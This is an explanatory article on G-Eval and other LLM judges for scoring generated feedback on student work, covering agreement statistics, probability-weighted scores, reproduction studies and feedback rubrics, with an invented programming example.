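# G-Eval and LLM judges for scoring generated feedback: what they measure, how they are biased and how to check them

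## Generated feedback and the models that score it

Generated feedback is commentary that a language model writes about a piece of work to help its author improve it. The work may be an essay draft, a program, an exam answer or a video of someone climbing a wall. Unlike a grade, which only rates the work, a comment tells the author what is wrong, what is right or what to try next. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes how older software attached prewritten messages to multiple-choice answers or used a classifier to pick one from a fixed list. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes a new comment for each answer.

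Teachers cannot write detailed comments in real time for hundreds of students. In *SEFORA*, a collection of college essays with their instructors' comments, Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) write that the work of commenting discourages the regular practice that students in writing courses need. Generated comments can be wrong, though, and it is hard for students to notice. Chen and colleagues review a 2023 test in which GPT-3.5-turbo explained the errors in 30 faulty beginner programs. It found at least one real error in 28 of them, but 15 of its explanations contained at least one false statement. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but anyone who picks a model or rewords a prompt still needs to know whether the comments are better.

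Having people rate generated feedback is slow. Chen and colleagues had three researchers rate 360 feedback messages on five criteria, which required up to 5,400 ratings. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues compared 74 combinations of model and prompt, most of which produced thousands of comments each, so they scored the comments automatically. Automatic scores can also be used to filter feedback. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) score several candidate comments on an essay, keep only the good ones and use them to train essay-scoring models.

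### An invented example

Chen and colleagues work with "Explain in Plain English" questions, in which a student reads a short function and describes its purpose in a sentence. The example below follows that format, with an invented function, student and comments.

```
def f(x):
    t = 0
    for n in x:
        if n > 0:
            t = t + n
    return t
```

The student writes, "It counts the positive numbers in the list." This is wrong, because the function adds the positive numbers. Given [5, 2], it returns 7, where a count would be 2. The student's answer receives three comments.

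| Name | Comment | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| The giveaway | "You are right that only the positive numbers matter. But the function does not count them: it adds them together and returns the sum." | Accurate, but hands over the answer |
| The hint | "Yes to 'positive'. Now try f([5, 2]): what comes back?" | Short and accurate |
| The warm comment | "Great work, you have clearly read this loop with care! You are very close. The function counts all the numbers, not only the positive ones, so drop the word 'positive' and your answer will be perfect." | Friendly and false |

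How bad the giveaway is depends on what the feedback is for. Chen and colleagues want early comments to nudge the student without revealing the answer, and later ones to reveal progressively more, ending with a worked solution. On a first attempt, the hint is therefore better than the giveaway. The warm comment is the worst of the three at any stage because it steers the student away from the only correct part of the answer.

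### Why counting shared words fails

Before LLMs, researchers mostly scored generated text with word-overlap metrics. The best known are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarization. Both need a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same task. BLEU measures roughly how much of the generated wording occurs in the reference, and ROUGE measures roughly how much of the reference's wording occurs in the generated text.

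This is tolerable when good answers tend to resemble each other, but good comments often differ. Suppose a teacher wrote the giveaway and it is used as the reference. The hint addresses the same mistake but shares only one word with it, "positive". The warm comment shares nine different words with it, including "function", "numbers" and "only". Word overlap therefore ranks the warm comment, which is false, above the accurate hint.

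The same thing happens with real comments. The SEFORA guidelines for human annotators treat "Too many repeated words" and "Try to broaden the vocabulary used" as the same point, though they share no words. When annotators rated 120 pairs of comments for similarity, BLEU and chrF (which counts shared strings of characters) had a correlation below 0.1 with their ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reports average correlations of about 0.17 to 0.21 between versions of ROUGE and human ratings of news summaries. However, in *Sentence-level Feedback Generation for English Language Learners* (2022), BLEU ranked whole systems much as people did, perhaps because the human comments followed templates, which narrows the wording. Even there, 23% of the test comments were correct but had a BLEU score below 50 out of 100.

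Metrics that compare meaning do better. They turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close two lists are. On the SEFORA pairs, most of these metrics had correlations below 0.3, and the best reached 0.67. The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview version, May 2026) followed the annotators' written guidelines, and its scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of two annotators' scores. The two annotators correlated at 0.76 with each other.

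Generated feedback can match a coach's comment in meaning without being useful. *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (Rai and Kovashka, 2026) describes a coach who explains that a basketball player releases the ball too late because the hips turn slowly, and that the player should rotate them faster. The generated remark "The shooter is shooting the ball poorly" agrees with the coach but doesn't tell the player what to change.

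More seriously, a reference contains only what one teacher chose to mention. Chen and colleagues describe a study of 103 student project proposals in which GPT-4 commented on aspects the instructor had not mentioned, and a human assessor approved 90% of these extra comments. A score based on similarity to the instructor's feedback would count all these extra comments as misses.

### LLM judges and their set-ups

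An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts. For feedback, the prompt usually contains the student's work, the comment and an instruction to rate the comment. The judge returns a score or verdict, often with an explanation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists the choices that define a judge: how many texts it evaluates at once, which criteria it applies and whether it gets a reference.

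In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one comment and scores it alone. In sample prompts from Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation*, the judge gives a quality score from 1 to 5 or answers yes or no on whether a text is consistent with its source. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two comments and picks the better one. A listwise judge ranks a longer list. Pointwise scores can be turned into comparisons by checking which text scored higher, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does this to test all the set-ups on the same data. Comparisons can't be turned into pointwise scores, because they don't show whether the better comment is good enough. A judge comparing the warm comment with another false one still picks a winner, even though neither is fit to send. This is why *RealMath-Eval* (2026) counts educational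 feedback among the uses that need pointwise scores.

A reference can also help a judge. For the invented question, it could be the correct description of the function, "adds up the positive numbers", rather than an example of good feedback. The judge then doesn't have to work out what the function does, so it can more easily catch the error in the warm comment. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), the judge reads an expert's answer and gives another answer 0 to 5 points for how well it covers the expert's main teaching points, even if the wording differs.

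The last choice is between one overall score and a separate score for each criterion. Chu and colleagues use separate trained evaluators for specificity, helpfulness and validity. Rai and Kovashka score coaching remarks separately for how specific they are and how easily the athlete could act on them. With separate scores, feedback that gives away the answer can get full marks for accuracy and low marks for leaving the student something to do, a difference that a middling overall score would hide.

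Some judges also use token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text so far (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025, *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*). It computes a probability for every possible token, so where a rating is due it may put 0.6 on "4", 0.3 on "3" and 0.1 on "5", although it prints only one of them. G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues introduced, averages the possible ratings, weighted by these probabilities.

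### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers test a judge by comparing its output with human labels, which are ratings or verdicts that people gave to the same comments. Several statistics summarize the comparison, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same judge.

Rank correlation measures whether judge and person put the comments in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Say a teacher ranks the hint first, the giveaway second and the warm comment last, while the judge swaps the top two. Kendall's tau looks at pairs: three comments make three pairs, the judge agrees on two and reverses one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Spearman's rho uses the differences in rank, *d*:

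$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{3 \times 8} = 0.5$$

Neither correlation depends on how high the scores are. If the teacher gives the three comments 5, 3 and 1 points and the judge gives them 5, 4 and 3, both correlations are a perfect 1, even though the judge gives the false comment 3 points instead of 1.

The simplest measure for yes-or-no verdicts is raw agreement, the share of comments on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a judge and a teacher each sort the same 100 comments into valid and invalid, with counts taken from a worked example in Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, and labels changed to fit feedback.

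| | Teacher: valid | Teacher: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: valid** | 90 | 5 |
| **Judge: invalid** | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90 comments out of 100. But each of them calls 95% of the comments valid, and two raters who handed out verdicts at random at that rate would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05$$

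In this formula, $p_o$ stands for the raw agreement (0.90) and $p_e$ for the chance agreement (0.905). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level, so this judge does very slightly worse than chance.

Two further rates measure the judge's accuracy on valid and invalid comments separately. The true positive rate (sensitivity in medical papers) is the share of valid comments that the judge passes, here 90 of 95, or 95%. The true negative rate (specificity) is the share of invalid comments that it rejects, here 0 of 5. The pass rate, which is the share of all comments that the judge marks as valid, does not reveal this failure. It is 95%, the same as the share that the teacher found valid, even though the judge passed all five invalid comments.

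In every row of the next table, raw agreement is 90%, and the judge and teacher disagree on ten comments, five in each direction. Only the mix of comments changes. The second row is also from Shankar and Bangdiwala, and the third adds an even split for comparison.

| Both say valid | Both say invalid | Raw agreement | Kappa | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 95% | 0% |
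| 85 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 94% | 50% |
| 45 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 90% | 90% |

The effect is just as large in real data. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) report that two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' eyes, yet kappa was 0.18. When they rearranged the data so that both verdicts were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between studies with different mixes of verdicts. Kappa can be low because one outcome really is rare or, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, because one rater leans heavily toward a single verdict, as a judge that passes nearly everything does.

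On rating scales, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement statistics can differ widely on the same set of scores. The programming-course judge with the 0-to-5 scale matched the expert exactly in 55% of cases and came within one point in 92%. Its weighted kappa was 0.66, Kendall's tau 0.71 and Spearman's rho 0.80. Reporting only one of these figures can make a judge look much better than reporting all of them.

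A judge with a true positive rate below 100% also throws away good comments. The judges in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) accepted only 88% of human-written comments on student essays as accurate and helpful. The researchers reread the 448 rejected comments and found that some deserved rejection, such as "same comment as earlier", while others were terse but legitimate, such as "comma after to".

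### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it measures the right quantity. Chehbouni and colleagues, who take these terms from the social sciences, attribute unreliability to random errors and invalidity to systematic ones. Averaging over repeated runs reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a judge that gives the warm comment 5 out of 5 for accuracy every time because it is responding to the friendly tone.

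*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges in March and April 2026 and found that some were consistent without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, repeated its own pairwise verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it also favored answers based on their position in the prompt. Each pair appeared in both orders, so each position should have won 50% of the time, but the actual share differed from that by 19 percentage points. On a benchmark of harder questions with objectively correct answers, the model's kappa was only 0.29.

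Reliability is easy to check by running the judge a second time. Checking validity requires an outside standard, in practice human labels, and these must also measure the right quality. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how three papers tested judges against SummEval, a widely used set of news summaries with human ratings for qualities such as fluency. Only one paper gave its judge the definition of fluency that the human raters used. Another wrote its own, and the third gave none. In the last two papers, correlating the judge's scores with the human ratings compares ratings of different things.

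## How G-Eval turns a task description into a score

G-Eval takes a task description and one criterion, and gives each text a score such as 3.43. Liu and colleagues at Microsoft built it in 2023 to score news summaries and chatbot replies, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the judges. It needs no reference text or training, so anyone can apply it to feedback by writing a new prompt.

### Building the prompt

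The user writes the first two parts of the prompt. The first is a task introduction, which explains what the judge will read and what it should rate. The second is the criterion, with a definition and a scale, often 1 to 5.

The model writes the evaluation steps itself. It receives only the introduction and the criterion, followed by the heading "Evaluation Steps:", and continues with a numbered list. For the coherence of a news summary, the steps were to find the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them in a logical order, and assign a score. Liu and colleagues call this an automatic chain of thought, after the reasoning that models write out before an answer. The name is a little misleading, because the model writes the steps before it has seen any text to score, so they are more like marking instructions than reasoning about a particular text.

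The full prompt contains the introduction, the criterion, the steps and the text to be scored, followed by a form with one blank where the model enters only a rating. A prompt for scoring the hint from the invented example on "guidance for improvement" could look like this. The steps are also invented, in the style that a model would produce.

```
You will read a short Python function, a student's description
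of it and a comment on that description. Rate the comment on
one criterion.
```

Evaluation criterion:
Guidance for improvement (1-5): how well the comment helps the
student find and correct the mistake. A comment rated 1 gives
no next step, or a wrong one. A comment rated 5 gives a clear
next step and leaves the student to work out the answer.

Evaluation steps:
1. Work out what the function does.
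2. Find what is wrong in the student's description.
3. Check whether the comment points to that mistake and gives
   the student something useful to do about it.
4. Choose a rating from 1 to 5.

Function:
def f(x):
    t = 0
    for n in x:
        if n > 0:
            t = t + n
    return t

Student's description:
It counts the positive numbers in the list.

Comment:
Yes to 'positive'. Now try f([5, 2]): what comes back?

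Evaluation form (scores only):
- Guidance for improvement:
```

The generated steps are worth reading before use because they can conflict with the form or leave out part of the criterion. In the published prompt for rating how engaging a chatbot reply is, the last step is to give a brief explanation, but the form allows only a score. Step 3 above omits the condition that the student should work out the answer, which could raise the rating of the feedback that gives it away.

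### Averaging over the possible ratings

The simplest score is the rating the model prints, but Liu and colleagues describe two problems with it. On some tasks one digit dominates, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the scores barely vary and correlate poorly with human ratings. Models also tend to print whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts get the same score.

G-Eval therefore multiplies each possible rating $s_i$ by the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model prints it, and adds up the results:

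$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Suppose the judge produces these probabilities for two of the invented comments.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The hint** | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| **The giveaway** | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The most likely rating is 3 for both, so a judge that printed it would tie them. The weighted sums differ:

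$$\text{hint: } 0.02 + 0.16 + 1.35 + 1.40 + 0.50 = 3.43$$

$$\text{giveaway: } 0.05 + 0.40 + 1.35 + 1.00 + 0.25 = 3.05$$

The hint scores 0.38 higher because more of its probability is on 4 and 5. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to yes-or-no verdicts, where the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A printed verdict alone loses most of this information about which texts are better.

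The probabilities show how likely the model is to print each rating, not how likely that rating is to be right. Averaging also hides how spread out the probabilities are, since half on 1 and half on 5 gives 3.00, the same score as putting all the probability on 3.

### Sampling when the probabilities are hidden

GPT-4 didn't expose its token probabilities in 2023, so Liu and colleagues estimated them. They ran each prompt 20 times at temperature 1, where the model samples each token according to its probability, and averaged the ratings. If 7 of the 20 ratings are 4s, the estimated probability of a 4 is 0.35.

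The estimate has a random error, which depends on how much single ratings vary. The variance of one rating is the average squared rating minus the square of the average:

$$\text{hint: } 12.49 - 3.43^2 \approx 0.73 \qquad \text{giveaway: } 10.15 - 3.05^2 \approx 0.85$$

With 20 samples for each comment, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73}{20} + \frac{0.85}{20}} \approx 0.28$$

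The true difference of 0.38 is about 1.4 standard errors, so 20 samples do not reliably separate the two comments. Over many repetitions of the procedure, the giveaway would score at least as high as the hint about one time in ten. Reducing the standard error to half the difference takes 44 samples per comment.

Sampling error matters much less for averages over many comments. If two feedback prompts each produce 200 comments with this much variation, sampling adds a standard error of only about 0.02 to the difference between their averages.

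### The original tests

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on three data sets with human ratings. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat contains 360 chatbot replies, rated for qualities such as how natural and engaging they are. QAGS tests whether news summaries are faithful to their articles. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human ratings. UniEval, a smaller model trained to evaluate text, was the best earlier method on all three.

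| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | QAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.474 | 0.417 | 0.575 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.401 | 0.585 | 0.461 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.514 | 0.588 | 0.611 |

These were strong results in 2023, but they depended heavily on the judge model. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval did worse than UniEval on both sets of summaries. GPT-4 also scored machine-written summaries above human-written ones, even when people preferred the human-written ones.

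None of the tests used feedback on anyone's work. To score a summary, a judge can compare it with the article in the prompt. Scoring the invented comments also requires working out what the function does and where the student went wrong, and good results on news summaries don't show that a judge can do that.

### What each part contributed

Liu and colleagues also reran GPT-4 on SummEval with parts of the method removed. The averages they reported don't match the mean of the four criteria in the same table, so this section gives both.

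| Version | Spearman, as printed | Spearman, mean of the four criteria | Kendall, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full G-Eval | 0.514 | 0.536 | 0.418 |
| Without generated steps | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.407 |
| Without probabilities | 0.502 | 0.519 | 0.446 |
| Bare request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 | 0.465 | 0.377 |

On either calculation, the generated steps and the probabilities each add less than 0.02 to the Spearman correlation. A bare request, with no task introduction, definition or steps, already achieves most of the correlation. Weighting by probability helped more with GPT-3.5, whose probabilities the team could read directly, raising the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

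Kendall's tau is higher without the probabilities, which Liu and colleagues attribute to ties. In tau-b, the usual version of the statistic, a tied pair counts as neither right nor wrong, and it also shrinks the denominator. A judge can therefore get a high tau by giving equal scores to outputs that are hard to rank.

Suppose a teacher ranks six comments from best to worst. A judge with whole-number ratings gives the best three a 4 and the other three a 3. Of the 15 possible pairs, it orders nine correctly and ties six:

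$$\tau_b = \frac{9 - 0}{\sqrt{15 \times 9}} \approx 0.77$$

A second judge keeps the two groups apart but also orders the comments within them, getting four of those six pairs right and two wrong:

$$\tau_b = \frac{13 - 2}{15} \approx 0.73$$

The second judge gives more correct information than the first but has a lower tau. Spearman's rho is higher for the second judge, at 0.89 versus 0.88 if each wrong pair is a swap of neighbors. The published results show the same pattern, which is a good reason to use Spearman when one judge ties often and the other doesn't.

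### Attempts to reproduce the results

Later in 2023, Chiang and Lee, in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, recalculated the correlations from the code and GPT-4 outputs that Liu and colleagues had released, and got quite different numbers. They also found that the released fluency prompt used a scale from 1 to 3, though the human raters had used 1 to 5, and that the released fluency results came from a prompt without generated steps. The original paper reports its largest gain from those steps on fluency.

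Chiang and Lee then tested the effect of the steps, using the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo. On SummEval, the steps raised the correlation with human ratings for coherence (from 0.34 to 0.45), consistency and relevance, but lowered it for fluency (from 0.36 to 0.32). On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference to the correlation for three qualities and lowered it for the fourth, whether a reply is grounded in the facts provided. Chiang and Lee weren't surprised, because the steps often just paraphrase the criterion.

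The results also depended on temperature. For coherence, G-Eval's correlation was 0.45 at temperature 1 and 0.36 at 0.3. A low temperature concentrates the samples on the most likely rating, so their average reflects less of the spread across ratings that G-Eval is designed to use.

In *AllSummedUp*, Herserant and Guigue (2025) ran G-Eval on SummEval with two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The table shows their Spearman correlations next to the original ones.

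| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (2025) | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.48 |

Gemma came close to GPT-4 on two criteria and beat it on consistency, but neither open model's fluency scores had any useful relation to the human scores. Herserant and Guigue generally reused published code, so the faulty fluency prompt may be the cause, though they don't test this. Qwen, the larger model, did worse than Gemma on every criterion and took about four times as long.

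Results on code vary even more by task. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), G-Eval's Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.69 for code translated between programming languages, 0.61 for newly generated code and 0.23 for written descriptions of code. Older automatic metrics did better than the LLM judges on the descriptions. Of the three tasks, judging descriptions is the closest to judging the student's answer in the invented example.

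### The average against the most likely rating

The original ablations left it unclear whether the averaging was worthwhile. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested it more thoroughly, with GPT-4o and three small open models. Each test item was a pair of responses with a known human preference, and a tie counted as half right. The average beat the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored single responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, averaging raised its accuracy on the RewardBench data set from 84% to 88%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 72% to 79%.

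Ties explain most of this. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the average was higher for the better response 72% of the time. A finer scale could not replace averaging, because the most likely ratings still tied on 20% of pairs when the scale had 99 levels instead of nine.

A 2026 variant extends the formula. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, average over *C* criteria and *K* repeated runs as well as over the ratings:

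$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{C \times K} \sum_{c,\,k} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{c,k}(s_i) \times s_i \right)$$

The part in brackets is the original G-Eval score for criterion *c* in run *k*. The full formula uses up to 20 rating levels, written as letters so that each is a single token. Digits cause trouble on fine scales because a model may write a score such as 3.8 as three tokens, "3", "." and "8", and the first token's probability doesn't describe the whole number (*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, 2026).

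In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a correct and an incorrect solution to a database task 100 times.

| Scoring rule | Correct one higher | Tie | Incorrect one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Averaging turned 88 ties into decisions, many of them wrong. It still helps when a system has to pick one of two comments, because it gets 69 choices right, compared with about 56 if the ties were broken at random. It works less well if someone reads any gap between two scores as a real difference in quality.

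Repeating the judgment and splitting the criterion into narrower ones both improved accuracy a little. On a larger set of coding solutions, accuracy rose from 74.7% with one run to 77.5% with 16. The gains shrank with more runs because the runs tended to make the same mistakes on harder cases. Each of three narrower criteria gave 75% to 76% accuracy, and combining them gave 78.3%.

### Reasoning before the rating

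G-Eval's form makes the judge give a score without first analyzing the text. When Chiang and Lee had GPT-3.5-turbo analyze each text before scoring it, without generated evaluation steps, its correlation with human ratings of coherence on SummEval was 0.64, compared with 0.45 for G-Eval. On every criterion, asking for an analysis or explanation worked at least as well as asking for only a score, even when the explanation came after the rating and so could not have informed it.

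Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite two years later. When they averaged the judges' possible scores, weighted by probability, leaving out the reasoning gave better results in 30 of 40 cases. The difference was tiny for GPT-4o on single responses (88.0% against 87.4%) and larger for Llama 3.1 8B (79.3% against 72.7%). Once a judge has written an argument for a 4, it puts nearly all its probability on 4. For GPT-4o, reasoning cut the spread of the ratings by more than half.

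The way each team combined reasoning with averaging may explain the conflict. Chiang and Lee drew 20 samples, each of which could contain a different analysis, so doubts about a text could still show up as different ratings. Wang and colleagues generated one piece of reasoning and read the rating probabilities after it, when the reasoning had already pointed to a rating. If this is right, a judge that reasons should be run several times, with new reasoning each time, and its ratings averaged across the runs. But reasoning doesn't always help. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) reports that asking a GPT judge to reason about meeting minutes gave lower correlations with human ratings than asking for scores directly.

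Reasoning also makes the rating's probabilities harder to locate, because digits in phrases such as "Step 2" can be mistaken for ratings. The code in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) searches for the word "Score:" and takes the next digit, which worked for at least 95% of outputs from two of the paper's judges. If a rating isn't among the 20 most likely tokens, the code gives it a probability of 0.00001.

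### Newer models hide their probabilities

Many of the strongest models no longer return the token probabilities that G-Eval needs. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which ones still do. GPT-6 Astra is too recent for that list, but *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) report that it rejects requests for token probabilities.

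| Model | Released | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 20 most likely tokens |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 most likely tokens |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 20 most likely tokens |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025 and February 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025 and March 2026 | 5 most likely tokens, in some configurations |
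| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | None |
| All Claude models | | None |

Five tokens are barely enough for a scale from 1 to 5, because a space or a word can displace a rating. Anyone using G-Eval with the strongest models of late 2026 has to sample repeatedly, as Liu and colleagues did in 2023, and accept the same sampling error.

Another option is to ask the judge how sure it is. In Hsiao's method, the judge answers true or false to a question about quality and gives its confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt warns the judge that it has been overconfident and tells it to argue for both answers before deciding. Hsiao compared this method with G-Eval on SummEval, using four GPT models that return probabilities. On the criteria that human raters disagree about, G-Eval's agreement with people held up better with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence held up better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This may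 be partly because the newer models return shorter lists of probabilities, which puts G-Eval at a disadvantage.

Whether the prompt helps also depends on the model. On a separate set of factual checks, the warning and the two-sided argument lowered the average of the true positive and true negative rates by 1.8 percentage points for older models and raised it by 0.7 points for newer ones. Findings from 2023 about how to word a judge's prompt may therefore no longer hold.

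### Fitting the score to human labels

G-Eval uses no human labels. Its user picks the criterion, and the method doesn't check whether people care about it. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead fits its score to human ratings. A model first proposes 17 ways to judge the task, such as single criteria and full rubrics. The program adds candidates from a library of 48 existing metrics, keeps those that seem relevant, and weights them so that the combined score tracks a set of fewer than 100 human labels.

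With the open model Qwen3 32B, this beat a plain LLM judge on all five tasks tested. For product descriptions, Kendall's tau was 0.38, against 0.27 for the plain judge, but for the helpfulness of chatbot replies the gain was negligible (0.342 against 0.334). With GPT-4o-mini, it failed on travel plans, where its tau was −0.03 and the plain judge's was 0.20. That data set had only 72 examples, few enough that the fitted weights could be unreliable.

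Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *SLMEval*, use human labels to correct a judge's comparisons between models. They studied a to-do-list app that sends users pep talks and suggestions for organizing their tasks, which are closer to feedback than news summaries are. For the suggestions, G-Eval with GPT-4 tended to rank models higher when people liked them less, with a correlation of −0.53 with human preferences. For the pep talks, the correlation was 0.19, or 0.41 without the probability weighting.

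Their own method gives each model *i* a strength $p_i$, estimated from a small set of human preferences. If the judge gives model *i* the score $S_{ij}$ in a comparison with model *j*, then model *i* wins when

$$p_i S_{ij} > p_j S_{ji}$$

The correlations rose to 0.48 for pep talks and 0.57 for suggestions, even though the judge was a compressed version of Llama 3.1. Some of this agreement results from the method itself, because the strengths come from human preferences between the same models. Each strength also describes a whole model, so the method can help choose which model should write the feedback but cannot identify that model's bad comments.

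### Different procedures under the same name

A score labelled "G-Eval" may not come from the original procedure. Daynauth and colleagues report two versions, one without the probability weighting that makes the scores continuous. Herserant and Guigue ran Gemma with default settings that exclude the least likely tokens, whereas Liu and colleagues sampled from all tokens.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, changes the arithmetic in two places. One change is to divide each rating's probability by the total for all five ratings. This is an improvement because a model usually gives some probability to tokens that aren't ratings. If the five ratings together had only 90% of the probability, the original formula would lower the hint's score from 3.43 to 3.09, close to the giveaway's 3.05, for a reason unrelated to the hint's quality.

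The textbook then divides the score by 5 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the lowest rating is 1, the worst possible comment still gets 0.20. The hint's 3.43 becomes 0.69. Kwok and colleagues' conversion maps the lowest rating to 0 and the highest to 1, which gives the hint 0.61. A rule that accepts comments scoring above 0.65 would therefore accept the hint only under the textbook's conversion.

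## What counts as good feedback, and what a score can capture

A score of 0.69 for the hint is useful only if it reflects something that matters to the student. Education researchers have proposed many criteria for good feedback, and some conflict.

### Theories of good feedback

The most cited account of good feedback is by John Hattie and Helen Timperley (2007). They say feedback should answer three questions for the student: "Where am I going?" (the goal), "How am I going?" (the progress so far) and "Where to next?" (the next step). They also distinguish four levels of feedback. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) uses these levels to sort GPT-4's comments on a statistics mock exam. The examples below are invented.

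| Level | What the feedback is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | How well the student did this exercise | "The function does not count the numbers." |
| Process | How to approach such exercises | "Trace the loop with a short list before you describe it." |
| Self-regulation | How students can check and manage their own work | "How could you test your description yourself?" |
| Self | The student as a person | "You are a natural programmer!" |

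Hattie and Timperley want feedback to move from the task toward the process and self-regulation, so that students learn something they can use beyond the exercise. They consider feedback about the self, which is usually praise, rarely effective. The warm comment opens with something close to such praise, so a judge that gives extra points for encouragement may be rewarding the least useful part of the comment. Herklotz and colleagues found that GPT-4's feedback mostly explained why an answer was right or wrong, and offered less advice on learning strategies or self-regulation.

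Valerie Shute's 2008 review of feedback research is more practical. As Chen and colleagues summarize it, feedback should tell students whether their answer is right and explain why. It should be specific but not so long that it overwhelms them, and it should help them try again without giving away the answer. They add that the tone should be conversational, because experiments on teaching materials, not feedback, found that people remember and apply lessons better when the text says "your lung" instead of "the lung".

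### From theory to criteria

The table compares four rubrics based on these ideas. Chen and colleagues wrote theirs for descriptions of code, and Chu and colleagues wrote theirs for essays. Scarlatos and colleagues (2024), whose rubric Chen and colleagues describe, worked with multiple-choice questions in school mathematics. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) evaluates feedback on short stories.

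| Criterion | Code | Mathematics | Essays | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | – | No incorrect statements | Diagnosis fits the marking rubric | Following the advice improves the story |
| Coverage of errors | Identifies at least one flaw | Points out errors | – | Addresses the biggest problem |
| Specificity | – | – | Refers to parts of the essay | Specific to this story |
| Guidance | Actionable | Good suggestion | Actionable | Following the advice improves the story |
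| Not revealing the answer | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Tone | Conversational, credits what is right | Positive | Part of guidance | Praise only where it fits |

Some gaps in the rubrics are justified. Chu and colleagues leave out "not revealing the answer" because an essay has no single correct answer. Other gaps are riskier. For example, the rubric for code has no separate criterion for false statements.

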